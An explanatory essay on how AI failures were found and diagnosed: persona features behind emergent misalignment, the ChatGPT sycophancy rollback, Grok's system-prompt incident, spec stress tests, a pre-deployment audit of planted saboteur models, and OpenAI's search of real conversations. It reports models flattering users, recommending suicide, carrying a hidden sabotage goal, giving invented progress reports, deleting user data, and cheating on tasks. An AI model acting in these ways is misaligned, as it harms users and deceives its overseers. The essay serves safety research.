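Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared the model before and after training on bad advice, using an SAE with 2.1 million features, and picked 1,000 that had become more active. They then steered with each one and kept the ten that best controlled the malicious behaviour. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.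 Several others concerned sarcasm. They concluded that training on bad advice had strengthened characters the model had learned in pretraining, and that this caused other bad behaviour too.

The diagnosis is good because turning the persona features up made a normal model malicious, and turning them down suppressed the malice in a misaligned one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models and traces the features to web documents about villains and domination.

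However, Wang and colleagues also found a clue in plain text that was easier to get. When they trained reasoning models to give bad answers, some wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona". Someone who read those passages could have reached the same general idea, but would not have found a feature they could turn up and down.

The toxic persona feature may also give early warning. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the score for malicious behaviour was still zero. Malicious answers appeared only when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature also separated all the misaligned models in the main experiments from the aligned ones. But the researchers had used their knowledge of the misbehaviour to choose the feature. To test whether they could have found it without that knowledge, they ranked features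 using only the training data. Four persona features appeared in the top 100, but an auditor would still have had to recognise them there.

Ordinary training repaired the misaligned model without using features. After 35 steps on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were malicious. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

The same project also found a fault that nobody had planted. An internal version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't raised the subject. The researchers describe this fault as previously unknown. It appeared in the model's answers to test prompts.

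### Published rules and prompts

People can read written rules and instructions without special tools, but the rules help to find failures only if somebody checks the model's behaviour against them. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released an update on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse doubtful ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, after users complained.

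OpenAI described the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, and none of its pre-release tests specifically measured flattery. OpenAI initially thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Although that reward had a plain name and a known purpose, nobody inferred from them what it would do in combination with the other changes. Testing directly for flattery would have been the obvious, easier method.

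Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a better case for readable instructions. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. In early July, anyone could read a new instruction for Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X.

Four days later, xAI apologized publicly and blamed an update to code outside the language model. The update had been active for 16 hours. The company experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Neither was the line that had attracted attention. Outsiders had formed a reasonable suspicion by reading the published prompt, but xAI identified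 the cause through experiments. Because the instructions were ordinary text, xAI could fix the fault by removing them.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic way to check models against published rules. The researchers generated more than 300,000 prompts that force a choice between two values, gave them to 12 leading models, and looked for prompts on which the models disagreed strongly. They then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with the Model Spec. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common on the prompts that produced strong disagreement.

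Here the written rules did help with detection, because without them the models' disagreement would have been only a difference of opinion. But three AI judges agreed only moderately about which answers broke the rules, partly because some rules are ambiguous or conflict with one another.

### Searches that used no internals

Two recent efforts to find hidden or unknown problems relied entirely on what models wrote and did. The first, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), tested Anthropic's audit. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a human auditor had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

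The auditor classified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence about the other two was hard to spot among thousands of transcripts showing milder faults. The auditor found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including one in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

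These saboteurs were planted, so this isn't a real failure, and they made no effort to hide, so it is weak evidence about subtle sabotage. But it sets a standard for reading tools, which would have to do better than a person who spends two hours reading well-chosen transcripts.

OpenAI searched for real failures in ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, kept the user waiting for hours with invented progress reports, and then admitted that it couldn't do the work. In another, it answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the user lost data.

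Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. That is a weak filter on its own. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, only 4% of these would, so the reasoning models still have to separate most of the violations from the rest. Newer models did this better than older ones on a test that experts had labelled. The method detected and diagnosed failures using only conversations, which it judged against the published rules. It will miss any failure that users don't react to, and a tool that reads the model's internals could help most with those.

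### Why the record favours successes

Nearly all these accounts come from companies that examined their own models, and often from the people who built the tools. Researchers choose case studies that show a method working. Nobody has published how often Anthropic's auditors read an NLA's descriptions and learned nothing, or reached a wrong explanation because of them. The cases show that reading a model's internals can help with a real failure, but without those numbers we can't tell how often it does.

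The published record also underrepresents methods that take little effort. A developer who uses a text search to find a fault will probably fix it without writing a paper. The record also can't include faults that no method has found.

The Mythos Preview system card reports a disappointing result of a kind that is rarely published. Anthropic wanted to know why later training had made the model more likely to cheat on tasks and to take actions that nobody had asked for. Its researchers found it hard to link these changes to particular features, partly because the effect of steering with a given feature often changed during training. In some cases, they found relevant training data by searching for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour.
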